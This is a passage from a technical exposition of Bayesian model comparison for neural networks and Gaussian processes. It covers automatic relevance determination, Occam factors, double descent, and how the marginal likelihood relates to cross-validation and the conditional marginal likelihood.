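| Cooling water | 13.0 | 13.5 | 13.0 | 14.8 |
| Heating water | 15.2 | 14.2 | 30.6 | 31.0 |
| Solar sensor | 3.20 | | 2.75 | 6.19 |

Most of the winning margin came from heating water. MacKay's networks correctly predicted that its relation to outdoor temperature would shift in the test period, while most other entries had a large systematic error. But the networks did better on heating water with ARD off, so the separate constants cannot directly explain the win, though switching ARD off raised the error on the validation data by 5% to 30%. The test period also included changes that no model could have learned from the training data. The students stayed away for a couple of weeks after the staff returned, and the computer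 science department moved to another building.

MacKay thought ARD's greatest contribution may have been guiding his choice of inputs. For heating water, it marked the current humidity as irrelevant but the 72-hour average as relevant. On part B, he had needlessly included time delays and the day of the week because he had not realised what the data were. ARD gave them all large α's, and he removed them.

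The entry also departed from MacKay's argument that Bayesian methods use all the data for fitting and need no validation set. He used the evidence successfully to set the constants, but calculating it for whole networks proved numerically troublesome, so he ranked about twenty networks per problem by their error on held-out data. He trained on only a quarter of the part A data and a third of the part B data, partly to save time.

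### When ARD switches an input off

For linear regression there is an exact answer to when α goes to infinity. The evidence condition is the same as for the constant fitted to three readings. For a coefficient with its own α, an unpenalised estimate ŵ and a standard error s, with everything else in the model fixed, it reads

1/α = ŵ² − s²

If the estimate lies within one standard error of zero, no finite α satisfies this, and the coefficient becomes zero. *Efficient Network Automatic Relevance Determination* (2025) proves a version for several outputs that share one α per input. An input stays in the model if the squared distance of its estimated coefficients from zero, measured in standard errors, averages more than 1 over the outputs.

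Shrinkage multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/z², where z = ŵ/s is the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero. An estimate 5 standard errors from zero keeps 96% of its value, one at 2 keeps 75%, and one at 1.2 keeps 31%. The estimate for an irrelevant input is more than one standard error from zero by chance 32% of the time, so about a third of irrelevant inputs remain in the model with reduced coefficients. About 1 in 20 irrelevant inputs have estimates about 2 or more standard errors from zero, and these keep at least three quarters of a coefficient that reflects only noise.

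Sharing one constant across several outputs reduces this risk. With ten outputs, an irrelevant input passes the test more often, 44% of the time, but its estimates keep at least three quarters of their size only about 2 times in 100,000, because the squared distances would have to average at least 4 over all ten outputs. An input to a neural network is in a similar position because one α governs its weights to every hidden unit, though the theorem does not cover networks.

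ARD is now most common in Gaussian processes, models that put a prior directly on functions instead of on weights. Neal showed that a network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units goes to infinity, if the prior on the weights scales suitably, and ARD carried over to Gaussian processes. In a Gaussian process, each input has a lengthscale, the distance one must move along that input before the function changes much. A very large lengthscale has the same effect as a very large α. *Sparsity by Default* (Cai, 2026) explains that a finite lengthscale on an irrelevant input adds flexibility without improving the fit, so the evidence increases as the lengthscale grows.

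In Cai's example, 120 observations depend on only the first of two inputs. The fitted lengthscales were 1.7 for the relevant input and about 140 for the other, and the fitted function was nearly flat along the second. Cai stresses that the irrelevant input is still formally in the model, because lengthscales become large but not infinite. This may be partly because the slope of the evidence fades as the lengthscale grows, so an optimiser eventually stops. Also, an irrelevant input does not improve the fit on average, but it sometimes does by chance, as the linear case shows.

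ARD therefore ranks the inputs, and the researcher must choose the cutoff. Cai prefers adding an artificial input known to be irrelevant and keeping only the real inputs that score clearly above it. The ranking can also depend on where the search began, because the evidence may have several peaks over the lengthscales, so Cai recommends starting from several points and distrusting the ranking if the results differ widely. This procedure usually gives the right answer with up to about twenty inputs and at most a few thousand observations. It becomes unreliable with many tens of inputs and few observations, and Cai then advises averaging over the lengthscales instead, under a prior in which most inputs are probably irrelevant.

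## What kind of simplicity the evidence rewards

Scientists preferred simple theories for centuries without agreeing on a reason. In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys built the preference into Bayesian inference explicitly, by giving simpler laws a higher prior probability. Fowlie traces a second version of Occam's razor to E. T. Jaynes in 1979 and, independently, Smith and Spiegelhalter in 1980. They compared a simple model with a more complex one that contained it, and found that the evidence is usually higher for the simple model when both can account for the data, even if their prior probabilities are equal. MacKay adopted this version and told neural network researchers that Bayes' rule automatically penalises complex models, but whether the evidence justifies Occam's razor depends on what counts as simple.

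### The argument and its premises

The case for the automatic razor rests on four premises:

1. Each model assigns a probability to every possible data set, and these probabilities add up to one.
2. A simple model concentrates its probability on fewer data sets than a complex model does.
3. The rival models have equal prior probabilities.
4. The modeller fixed each model's prior over its parameters before seeing the data.

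If all four hold and both models could have produced the data, the simple model is usually more probable.

A model's probabilities over all possible data sets add up to one only if its prior does too, and some popular priors don't. The cubic spline prior penalises only curvature, so, as MacKay notes, it doesn't restrict straight lines. Every height and slope is then equally plausible, and the Occam factor for those two parameters is undefined until the modeller limits their range.

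It is harder to fix the priors in advance, since MacKay recommends trying many priors on the same data. Scientists usually work this way, but someone who has seen the data can tailor a prior to them. A little tailoring does little harm because, as with Good's bound, trying 100 variants weakens the result by at most a factor of 100, which is small compared with Hermite functions' advantage in evidence on data set Y.

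### The Sure Thing hypothesis

Jaynes's "Sure Thing" is the extreme case of a model tailored to the data, because it gives the observed data a probability of 1. Suppose a coin lands heads 18 times in 20 tosses. A model with an unknown bias, every value being equally plausible beforehand, gives the exact sequence of heads and tails a probability of 1 in 3,990. The Sure Thing's evidence is therefore 3,990 times higher. It is also as simple as a model can be in the sense of the Bayesian Occam's razor, since it has no free parameters and puts all its probability on a single data set.

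The problem is the equal priors, because each of the 2²⁰ possible sequences, about a million, has its own Sure Thing. If the family of Sure Things has a prior probability of ½, each member gets about 1 in 2.1 million, and the unknown-bias model is now favored 263 to 1 over the member that matches the data. The family as a whole makes the same predictions as a fair coin, because it spreads the probability evenly over all sequences.

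A modeller therefore still needs priors over models. MacKay describes one way to set them, which Patrick and Wallace used for their theories of stone circles. They judged each theory partly by the length of the computer program needed to decode data written in its terms. A Sure Thing's program has to contain all the data, so its prior probability is tiny. MacKay calls this a second razor and leaves it out of his own comparisons because he argues that with enough data the evidence will always matter more. That is true of a fixed set of models but not of the Sure Thing, whose prior probability has to halve with every additional toss.

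Fowlie agrees with Neal that Bayesians don't need to add a penalty for complexity, because Bayesian inference already applies whatever is valid in Occam's razor. The Sure Thing doesn't contradict this, because its low prior reflects the size of the family it belongs to, and a complexity penalty would not have ruled it out.

### Simple does not mean few parameters

The premise that simple models concentrate their predictions is false if "simple" means having few parameters, as it usually does. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have one parameter. Because α can be arbitrarily large, the curves can oscillate fast enough to match any pattern of ups and downs at any number of suitably placed points.

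The evidence penalises such a model heavily, even though it has only one parameter. Suppose there are 20 readings scattered between x = 0 and x = 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. If α could lie anywhere from 0 to 1,000, the readings narrow it to an effective width of about 0.14, and the Occam factor is about 1/7,300. A straight line has two parameters, its height at the centre and its slope. If each could lie between −1 and 1, the line's Occam factor is about 1/370, so the penalty on the one-parameter model is about 20 times as large.

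MacKay's own demonstrations include the opposite case, a model that can gain parameters endlessly without a growing penalty. Adding fixed-width bumps to a radial basis function model, for example, does not lower its evidence. For splines, the effect depends on the exponent p, which sets how fast the penalty on a wave rises with its frequency. MacKay found that adding waves lowered the evidence for p = 0 and p = 1 but not for p = 3, 4 or 6, while p = 2 seemed borderline.

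The pattern comes from the prior. The coefficient of a wave of frequency h has prior variance 1/(αh^p), so the prior variance of the curve at any point is the sum of 1/h^p over all the waves, divided by α. The table gives this sum.

| Exponent p | 10 waves | 100 waves | 1,000 waves | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 1 | 2.93 | 5.19 | 7.49 | none |
| 2 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
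| 3 | 1.198 | 1.202 | 1.202 | 1.202 |

For p = 0 or 1, adding waves lets the curve range more widely, so the model spreads its probability over more data sets. For p = 3, the first ten waves supply 99.6% of the curve's variance, so the next thousand hardly change the model's predictions. For p = 2, the curve's variance levels off as waves are added, but the variance of its slope keeps growing in proportion to their number, which probably explains the borderline result.

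MacKay defines a model's complexity as the range of predictions it makes about the data, in contrast to measures based on its capacity to fit or the length of its description. Under this definition, simple models necessarily concentrate their predictions, and the argument for Occam's razor is sound. But it then supports only the conclusion that a model deserves more belief if it predicted the data more sharply, which is a weaker claim than the traditional maxim that one should not multiply entities.

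Fowlie compares two laws for a falling object, a quadratic with two unknown constants and a cubic with three. He takes four measurements one at a time, and the quadratic law predicts them better by factors of 1.2, 2.9, about 18 and about 2, in that order. Most of the final ratio of about 120 comes from the third measurement. By then the first two points have nearly determined the quadratic law's constants, so it makes a sharp prediction, while the cubic law still allows a broad range.

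Particle physicists call the same idea naturalness. A theory is unnatural if its constants must take very precise values to agree with experiment. From the 1980s, this principle led many physicists to favour theories, such as supersymmetry, that predicted new particles within reach of the Large Hadron Collider. The particles did not appear, and critics attacked the principle. Fowlie defends its reasoning, arguing that a theory that needs fine-tuning gave the observed results a low probability in advance. The probabilities describe what a physicist could reasonably believe about the constants, so the argument does not assume that the constants were drawn at random.

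### Networks without a size limit

Neal applied this to neural networks. Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum over H hidden units, and each output weight has the same prior variance whatever H is. Going from 10 hidden units to 1,000 then multiplies the prior variance of the output by 100, so the larger network's prior typically produces functions ten times as large. This lowers the larger network's evidence if the data are of ordinary size.

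Neal's remedy was to divide the prior variance of each output weight by H, which keeps the variance of the output the same for any number of units. The output is then a sum of many small independent contributions, so by the central limit theorem the outputs at any set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution as H grows, which is the Gaussian process limit described earlier. Networks with 1,000 and 10,000 units are both close to this limit, so they make almost the same predictions about any data set and have almost the same evidence.

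This is why Neal saw no statistical reason to limit a network's size. Limiting it would also imply a belief that the true function came from a small network, which hardly anyone holds. Neal proved that the infinite-width limit exists but did not give the covariances needed to use it. Williams, in *Computing with Infinite Networks*, calculated them for certain priors and types of hidden unit. With these covariances, one can predict with infinitely many hidden units in time that grows as the cube of the number of training examples.

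Barber and Bishop found no peak in the evidence when they sampled, so MacKay's peak at 10 to 12 hidden units on the robot arm may not be a real counterexample. The Gaussian approximation is a more likely cause of his peak than unscaled priors, because he re-estimated the output weights' α for every network, which does much of the scaling automatically.

Rasmussen and Ghahramani describe two camps among Bayesians, one using the evidence to choose a model's size and the other making the model as large as possible. They show that either approach can seem right on the 24 noisy points from a step function mentioned earlier. The points form two groups, one of 16 and one of 8, and the models are sums of waves up to a maximum frequency. When every wave had the same prior variance, the evidence peaked at a maximum frequency of about 6. That model's curve dipped in the gap between the two groups, with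 narrow error bars around the dip. When the prior variance was inversely proportional to the cube of the frequency, the evidence rose as they added waves, then stayed flat however many more they added. The predictions also stopped changing, and the error bars in the gap looked more reasonable.

The peak came from a bad prior, as with MacKay's poorly chosen polynomials, and the model at the peak was confidently wrong. In the better family, Occam's razor still applied, but to the exponent that controls roughness. Rasmussen and Ghahramani conclude that the evidence penalises complex functions, however the model produces them. Their examples are small, with one input and a model that can be solved almost exactly, but their reasoning about priors does not depend on problem size.

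### Gelman and MacKay on small models

In 2011 the statistician Andrew Gelman wrote that he hated the Occam factor material in MacKay's textbook. He quoted Neal's view that deliberately limiting a model's complexity is fruitless when the problem is evidently complex. Neal argued that if a simple model does better than a complex one, the right response is to find a different complex model that captures whatever made the simple one work.

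MacKay replied that he agreed completely. He too wanted very large models and rejected an arbitrary bias towards small ones. But he argued that honest Bayesian modelling shows the effect of Occam's razor whether or not the modeller wants it. For example, even when a curve has infinitely many parameters, the posterior for α still peaks above the values that would fit the data best. He also thought the effect worth understanding because people who ignore how much the region of plausible parameter values shrinks between prior and posterior often write sampling programs that get model comparison wrong.

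Gelman accepted the example but still disliked calculations that give, say, a 60% probability that a coefficient is exactly zero. He preferred to keep every coefficient and shrink it continuously towards zero.

The two approaches can give quite different answers. In the earlier example, 25 measurements average 0.5 and the prior range has width 20. If the two models start with equal probabilities, the true value has a 64% probability of being exactly zero, and averaging over both models gives an estimate of 0.18. A single model with a Gaussian prior, whose width is chosen to maximize the evidence, gives 0.42.

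Both calculations can take place inside the larger model. Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, use an identity called the Dickey–Savage ratio. If the smaller model is the larger one with a coefficient fixed at zero, and the priors match, then

evidence for the smaller / evidence for the larger = posterior density at zero / prior density at zero

where both densities belong to the larger model. In the example, the prior density at zero is 1/20, or 0.05, and the posterior density there is 0.088. Their ratio is 1.75, the same as the evidence ratio found earlier. The smaller model gains if the data have made zero more plausible than it was.

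The remaining disagreement is therefore about whether exactly zero deserves its own lump of prior probability. It does for a possible drift in the strength of gravity, but hardly for the effect of income on voting, where equal priors would assign half the probability to there being no effect at all, which nobody believes. MacKay's own principles support Gelman in cases like voting. Fowlie notes similar doubts in other fields, including Francis Crick's warning that simplicity is a dangerous guide in biology.

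### Networks that fit their data exactly

Many modern networks have far more parameters than training examples. They fit the training data perfectly, errors included, and still do well on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this benign interpolation and examine attempts to explain it by a preference for simplicity.

The older explanation of successful learning relies on a theorem about capacity. In two-class problems, the capacity of a set of classifiers is the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. If the capacity is finite and there are enough data, then with high probability every classifier in the set has nearly the same error on new data as on the training data. The theorem assumes only that old and new examples come independently from the same source. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, uses this result to justify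 the razor, since anyone who wants such a guarantee has to trade fit for simplicity, whether or not the truth is simple.

The theorem does not cover benign interpolation. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in an image data set with random ones, and standard networks still learned them almost perfectly, so the networks' capacity is evidently enormous. Noise is a further difficulty. If even the best possible classifier is wrong 10% of the time, a network with no training errors must have a gap of at least 10 percentage points between its training error and its error on new data, however much data it is trained on.

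Capacity depends on whether any setting of the weights fits a given labelling, while the evidence depends on how much prior probability falls on settings that fit it. The ability to fit noise therefore does not by itself count against a model. With ten classes and N images there are 10^N labellings, so the average probability of a labelling is 10^−N. A network that can fit a random labelling may still give it a probability far below this average, while giving the real labels a probability far above it.

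In newer explanations of benign interpolation, training picks the simplest of the many functions that fit the data exactly, for example the one with the smallest weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this calls individual functions simple, while the theorem is about sets of functions. A function that is short to describe in one notation may be long in another. They know of no result that connects the simplicity of a single function to its performance on new data, so in their view these explanations appeal to simplicity without the theorem's support.

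MacKay's framework expresses a preference for small weights as a Gaussian prior. As β goes to infinity in M = αE_W + βE_D, minimizing M selects the exact fit with the smallest E_W. Because the prior makes the preference an explicit assumption, one can compare it with other assumptions using the evidence. This comparison offers less than the capacity theorem, since it ranks assumptions without guaranteeing that any will work.

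Polson and Sokolov argue that double descent, the tendency of test error to fall, rise and fall again as a model grows, only appears to conflict with Occam's razor. They fitted Legendre polynomials to 20 noisy points from the curve sin(5x), with noise of standard deviation 0.3. The best of the small models had degree 5. Test error rose to a sharp peak near degree 20, where the number of coefficients matches the number of points, and fell again beyond degree 30. They attribute the second fall to the prior on the parameters within each model.

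The peak occurs because only one polynomial with 20 coefficients passes through all 20 points, and it can swing wildly. With 51 coefficients, infinitely many do, and the fitting method gives the one with the smallest coefficients. But fitting the points exactly amounts to assuming zero noise, which causes much of the error near the peak. In a direction in parameter space that the data barely constrain, with λ = 0.01, noise gives the unpenalized estimate a variance of 1/λ, or 100. With α = 1, the variance is λ/(λ + α)², or about 0.01. Setting α and β by the evidence should therefore remove most of the peak.

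Two of their claims go too far. They recommend using a very large model instead of choosing a degree, but their example shows only that degree 50 beats degree 20, which does very badly, not that it beats degree 5. They also say that the evidence always favours models with fewer dimensions. But in their own plot the evidence rises with polynomial degree before it falls, and it does not favour fewer dimensions for MacKay's splines or Rasmussen and Ghahramani's scaled waves.

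### A razor learned in training

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can pick up a task from examples in their input without changing their weights. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) tested what transformers do when a simple and a complex explanation both fit. They trained small transformers on sequences from order-1 Markov chains, where the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last symbol, and order-3 chains, where they depend on the last three. Any order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the two earlier symbols don't matter, so a transformer that always assumed order 3 would never be strictly wrong.

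Given a new order-1 sequence, the trained transformers predicted the next symbol from how often each symbol had followed the last one. Given an order-3 sequence, they used the last three symbols. Deora and colleagues attribute this to the evidence. With three possible symbols, an order-1 chain has 6 free probabilities and an order-3 chain has 54, so the order-3 family spreads its probability over many more sequences. A network that minimises its average error over both kinds of sequence will approximate the Bayesian average, in which the order-1 family dominates whenever it is sufficient.

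All four premises of the razor hold here by construction. The training sequences define the prior, both kinds of chain are equally common, and everything is fixed before the transformer receives a new sequence. The result shows that a network can learn to apply the razor when its training data satisfy the premises.

Deora and colleagues found a similar preference in OpenAI's GPT-4, where nobody controlled the prior. They gave it strings of bits whose labels fitted two rules, copying the first bit or taking the majority of the second, fourth and fifth, and it consistently followed the copying rule. Five bits allow five rules that copy one bit and ten that take a majority of three, so the evidence favours copying by only 2 to 1, which explains little of the preference. The preference may instead come from copying being much more common in GPT-4's training text. It would then be a prior over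 models, of the kind that Wrinch and Jeffreys specified by hand.

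## Why the evidence and the test error can disagree

Most people who train a network want good predictions, so the evidence is useful to them only if models with high evidence also predict well. On data set X, ranking the splines by evidence on the 37 training points gave a similar order to ranking them by error on 90 test points. MacKay took this as a sign that the evidence might reliably predict performance on new data, then gave five reasons why it might not.

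### MacKay's five reasons

The test error is noisy. Even the true curve misses each test point by a random amount, and its total squared error on 90 points typically varies by about 15% from one test set to another. Models tested on the same points share much, but not all, of this noise, so a small difference in their test errors may be due to chance.

The evidence can also favor the wrong model, since it only gives odds. Suppose one of two models is true, they start with equal probabilities, and their log evidences differ by 2 nats. The odds are then 7.4 to 1 for the model with higher evidence, so the other model is true in about 12% of such cases.

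Two models can also make the same predictions but have different evidence. If their most probable curves are identical, so are their test errors, but the model with the broader prior usually has a larger Occam penalty, as with the prior ranges of width 20 and 2,000 in the earlier example of 25 measurements.

MacKay's fourth reason is that the test error normally measures a single curve, the most probable one, while the evidence depends on every plausible curve. He expected averaging the test error over the posterior to give a closer match, but that average is harder to compute.

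MacKay found the last reason the most interesting, which is that all the models under comparison may be poor. If the regulariser does not suit the problem, the α with the highest evidence often does not have the lowest test error. This happened with the robot arm, where the bad assumption was a single α for all the weights.

MacKay wrote that "a failure is an opportunity to learn", and he thought that a researcher who finds a disagreement should look for the bad assumption and try new models until one makes the data more probable, rather than simply adopt the test error as the criterion. Someone who uses only the test error will pick the best of several poor models without finding out that they are all poor. His example was image reconstruction, where he thought progress had stalled for years because nobody set α by the evidence. When Gull did so, the images were very unsatisfactory, which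 showed that the regulariser was poor. The search for better regularisers produced the priors used in the best methods of 1991. MacKay therefore recommended using the evidence and cross-validation in parallel, and said that the relation between them still needed formal work.

### The evidence as a chain of predictions

The relation follows from the product rule of probability, by which the probability of two things together is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Applied to data points t₁ to t_N, and with logarithms taken, it gives

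log P(D | H) = log P(t₁ | H) + log P(t₂ | t₁, H) + … + log P(t_N | t₁, …, t_{N−1}, H)

Each term is the log probability the model gave to a point after learning from the points before it. MacKay's textbook uses this formula to explain how the evidence differs from leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each point from all the others. Leave-one-out cross-validation measures the average of only the last term over random reorderings of the data. The evidence includes every term, including the one for the first point, which the model predicts before learning from any data.

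When a constant is fitted to the readings 2, 3 and 4 with α = β = 1, the predictive distribution before any data is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, with 1 each from the prior and the noise. Its log density at the first reading is −2.27. After updating on that reading, the predictive mean is 1, and the log density at the second reading is −2.46. After updating on both, the log density at the third is −3.10. Apart from rounding, these add up to −7.82, the log evidence found earlier. If the readings arrive in the opposite order, the log densities are −5.27, −1.46 and −1.10, with the same total.

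A model can have lower evidence than another because of a few early predictions. Suppose two models each learn from ten points. Model A has a vague prior and predicts the first point very badly, but predicts the rest well after learning from it. Model B's predictions are mediocre for all ten points.

| Model | First point | Each later point | Log evidence | Total without the first point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
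| A | −8 | −1 | −17 | −9 |
| B | −1.5 | −1.5 | −15 | −13.5 |

The evidence favours B by 2 nats, but if the pattern continues, A will give the eleventh point about 1.6 times the probability that B does. Without the first point's score, the evidence favours A by 4.5 nats, or 90 to 1. An ordinary model can have a first score of −8. For example, an unknown constant with a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 1,200 would get that score on any reading much smaller than 1,200.

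As data are added, A's log evidence gains half a nat on B's with every point. The two are equal at 14 points, and A is 43 nats ahead at 100. The evidence and the test error disagree for longer when the better model starts further behind or its later advantage per point is smaller.

### An average over every test set

Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, turned the chain into an exact identity. Since the total is the same for every order of the data, it is also the average over all orders. In a random order, the model predicts the fifth point, say, from four others chosen at random. Averaged over all orders, that term is a cross-validation score that leaves out all but four points. In general, leave-p-out cross-validation holds out p points, fits the model to the rest, averages the log probability of the held-out points, and repeats this for every possible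 choice of p points. If S(p) is the resulting score, then

log P(D | H) = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(N)

The table shows the scores for the three readings under the two values of α compared earlier.

| Readings held out | Readings learned from | Score at α = 1 | Score at α = 0.115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −3.68 | −2.55 |
| 2 | 1 | −2.26 | −1.74 |
| 1 | 2 | −1.88 | −1.61 |
| Total (log evidence) | | −7.82 | −5.90 |

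The weaker prior, α = 0.115, scores better in every row, but 1.13 nats of its 1.92-nat lead come from the first row, where the model has no training data. Under leave-one-out cross-validation, the third row, its lead is only 0.27 nats.

The identity shows that the evidence is related to prediction. For 37 points there are about 137 billion possible test sets, and the evidence accounts for all of them in one integral. Fong and Holmes also prove that the log evidence is the only score built up one prediction at a time whose total doesn't depend on the order or grouping of the data. Ordinary cross-validation requires choosing how many points to hold out, and that choice can change the ranking.

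The evidence gives a prediction made from two points the same weight as one made from two thousand. According to Fong and Holmes, a tenth of the terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data. The term S(N) holds out all N points, so it depends entirely on the modeller's choice of prior, and a vague enough prior can make it arbitrarily low. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) gives the same identity and remarks that it seems odd to use validation sets as large as the whole data set.

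### Testing a prior or choosing a posterior

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, argue that researchers have used the evidence for the wrong purpose. The evidence measures how well the prior predicted the training data, but someone choosing between trained models wants to know how well each posterior will predict new points from the same source. A model with a diffuse prior can have low evidence and still quickly reach an excellent posterior, as model A does.

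Lotfi and colleagues do not object to the evidence as a test of fixed theories. In the early twentieth century, astronomers explained irregularities in Mercury's orbit by an unseen planet, by debris, or by a change to Newton's law of gravity. General relativity also fitted the orbit, but unlike its rivals it could not have fitted many other orbits, so its evidence is much higher. The early predictions should count here, because a theory that must be adjusted to the orbit before it can predict it deserves less credit. Lotfi and colleagues also accept that the evidence works very well for choosing the lengthscales of Gaussian processes, where it often beats cross-validation.

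They argue, however, that choosing constants by the evidence can cause underfitting, because a prior wide enough to include the best parameters may also include many bad ones. For example, suppose a model has one parameter w, and only values close to 1 or close to 10 fit the data. The two regions are equally wide, but values near 10 make the data five times as probable. The prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, with a standard deviation of either 1 or 10. The evidence is proportional to the prior density at 1 plus five times the prior density at 10, which is 0.242 for the narrow prior and 0.161 for the wide one. The evidence favours the narrow prior by 1.5 to 1, but the region near 10 has a posterior probability of only about 10⁻²¹ under that prior, compared with 75% under the wide one.

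With twice as much data of the same kind, values near 10 would fit 25 times as well, and the evidence would favour the wide prior by 2.7 to 1. Lotfi and colleagues also say that this kind of underfitting disappears as data accumulate. Part of the problem is also treating odds of 1.5 to 1 as certainty. Averaging over the two priors instead would give the region near 10 a probability of 30%.

Lotfi and colleagues most directly criticize MacKay's advice to keep looking for models with more evidence. A researcher who searches widely enough will find a prior concentrated on parameters that fit the training data too closely. Much like the Sure Thing, such a prior has very high evidence but predicts badly. Lotfi and colleagues produced one such overconfident model by training a neural network to serve as the mean of a Gaussian process prior. They agree that a mismatch between evidence and test error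 is a reason to re-examine one's assumptions, but they think talk of Occam's razor has led people to believe that widening the search is safe.

This is more serious when the search can adjust more. In the ten-point example, MacKay would have noticed that A's prior was too vague and narrowed it rather than choose B. If that raised A's first score from −8 to −2, its log evidence would be −11, 4 nats above B's, and the evidence and the predictions would agree. Changing one constant this way is fairly harmless, because MacKay's method includes an Occam factor for the constants it sets and Good's bound limits how much a few extra attempts can mislead.

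Neither safeguard helps when the prior contains thousands of adjustable numbers and the researcher maximises over all of them. The Occam factor penalises only the parameters one integrates over. The learned mean breaks MacKay's rule of maximising over only a few variables. But *Bayesian Interpolation* tells readers to invent as many priors as they want and let the data choose, without saying that the number of adjustable constants matters. The criticism is fair of that advice, but not of the method as MacKay used it, with one to three constants on the robot arm and 28 in the energy contest.

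Lotfi and colleagues also dispute MacKay's fourth reason, that the evidence is a measure of the whole posterior. The part of the log evidence that measures fit averages the log likelihoods of individual parameter settings, while a Bayesian prediction averages their probabilities before taking the log. Suppose two groups of network weights fit the training data equally well but give a new outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. A prior that allows both groups has the same evidence as a prior that allows only one. If the outcome occurs, the averaged prediction of 0.6 has a log probability of −0.51, while the log probabilities of the two separate predictions average −0.65. The evidence therefore does not reflect how much a variety of solutions would improve predictions.

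This objection is correct but limited in scope. In the chain form, every term is a prediction averaged over the current posterior, so averaging raises the evidence wherever it improved predictions on the training points. The evidence misses only the disagreements between solutions that the training data did not reveal, though large networks may have many of these.

### The conditional marginal likelihood

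Lotfi and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which is to leave out the early terms of the chain. Their conditional marginal likelihood is the probability of the later data given the earlier data, and its logarithm is

log P(t_m, …, t_N | t₁, …, t_{m−1}, H) = Σ log P(t_i | t₁, …, t_{i−1}, H), summed from i = m to N

To calculate it, one fits the model to the first m − 1 points, uses the posterior as the prior, and computes the evidence for the remaining points. In the ten-point example with m = 2, this gives −9 for A and −13.5 for B.

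The 25 measurements that averaged 0.8 show how conditioning on the first reading reduces the influence of the prior. The evidence ratio for an unknown value over exactly zero was 75 to 1 when the prior range had width 20, but 0.75 to 1 at width 2,000. If the first reading was 0.8 and we condition on it, the ratio is about 430 to 1 at either width, because the posterior after that reading is a Gaussian of standard deviation 1 in both cases.

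The idea has precedents. In 1996, Berger and Pericchi used a small part of the data to turn a prior with infinite total probability into a usable one, so that they could compare models whose evidence would otherwise be undefined. Fong and Holmes proposed scoring a model only after a preparatory phase that uses perhaps 10% or 50% of the data, and averaging the score over all the ways to choose the preparatory points. Lotfi and colleagues mention an averaged version, but it takes a lot of computation for networks, so they use a single split. Their result therefore depends on which points come first.

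Fong and Holmes tested their version on 100 points from a straight line with slope 0.5 and noise of standard deviation 1. They compared a constant, a straight line and a quadratic. The table shows the scores for a vague prior on the slope and the curvature, with a standard deviation of 100. The preparatory scores are rescaled to 100 points.

| Model | Log evidence | After 10 preparatory points | After 50 | After 90 |
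|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −158.8 | −153.8 | −153.2 | −153.1 |
| Straight line | −160.8 | −150.9 | −149.7 | −149.4 |
| Quadratic | −166.9 | −152.3 | −150.1 | −149.5 |

The evidence wrongly favours the constant by 2 nats, while the other three scores favour the straight line. With prior standard deviations of 1 or about 0.3, the evidence also favours the straight line.

The table also shows that using more preparatory points makes the straight line harder to distinguish from the quadratic. The straight line's lead falls from 1.4 nats after 10 points to 0.4 after 50 and 0.2 after 90, because the data fix the quadratic's unnecessary coefficient close to zero and the two models then predict almost the same thing. Fong and Holmes cite a 1993 result by Shao that leave-one-out cross-validation does not reliably find the true linear model however much data there is, and that doing so requires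 holding out nearly all the data. This difficulty matters to a scientist who wants to know whether the law is a straight line, but hardly at all to someone who only wants predictions.

The conditional version is also easier to estimate, because parameters drawn from the prior of a large network almost never fit the data, while parameters drawn from a posterior based on part of the data fit the rest fairly well. Lotfi and colleagues recommend the conditional version for setting thousands of constants at once, which is impractical with cross-validation, and expect it to help most when data are scarce. They do not claim that it prevents overfitting, and adjusting constants to maximise it still fits them to the withheld points.

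### Kirsch's critique and the learning curve

In the ICLR blog post *On Bayesian Model Selection*, Kirsch (2024) doubts that the conditional marginal likelihood is the right replacement for the evidence. The argument uses a learning curve, which plots a model's expected loss on the next point (the negative log probability) against the number of points it has learned from. The area under the whole curve is the negative log evidence, averaged over data orders. The area under the right-hand part is the conditional version, and the height at the right-hand end is the leave-one-out cross-validation loss.

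A poor prior makes the curve start high and fall slowly. A model that cannot represent the truth levels off at a higher loss, however much data it gets. If one model is better in both respects, all three scores agree. If one has the better prior and the other can come closer to the truth, the curves cross, and the ranking depends on the score and the amount of data. With unlimited data, the final loss determines the ranking and the scores agree again, but for a neural network this may take more data than is available.

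The curve makes MacKay's advice to use the evidence and cross-validation in parallel more specific. If a model scores worse than its rival only on the early terms, the problem is its prior, and a better one may be enough to fix it. If it scores worse on the late terms, its basis functions or noise model are more likely to be wrong. MacKay treated both kinds of failure as a signal to search for new models, but only the second affects the predictions of a model that has learned from plenty of data.

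Kirsch finds that a quantity close to cross-validation is often the more reliable guide for someone who will train a model once and then use it. The conditional marginal likelihood differs because the model learns from each withheld point before predicting the next. In the earlier example, with readings 2, 3 and 4 at α = 1, conditioning on the first reading gives the other two a conditional score of −2.46 − 3.10 = −5.56. If the model has to predict both from the first reading alone, as in an ordinary validation test, the score is −2.46 − 4.12 = −6.58. Most models in use do not update after each prediction, but the conditional score suits those that do, including language models that learn a task from examples in their input.

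| Score | What the model does | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Predicts every point in turn, starting from the prior | Which theory, with its prior, predicted these data better? |
| Conditional marginal likelihood | Learns from part of the data, then predicts the rest in turn while still learning | Which model will do better as it goes on learning? |
| Cross-validation or validation loss | Learns from most of the data, then predicts held-out points without further learning | Which trained model will predict better as it stands? |

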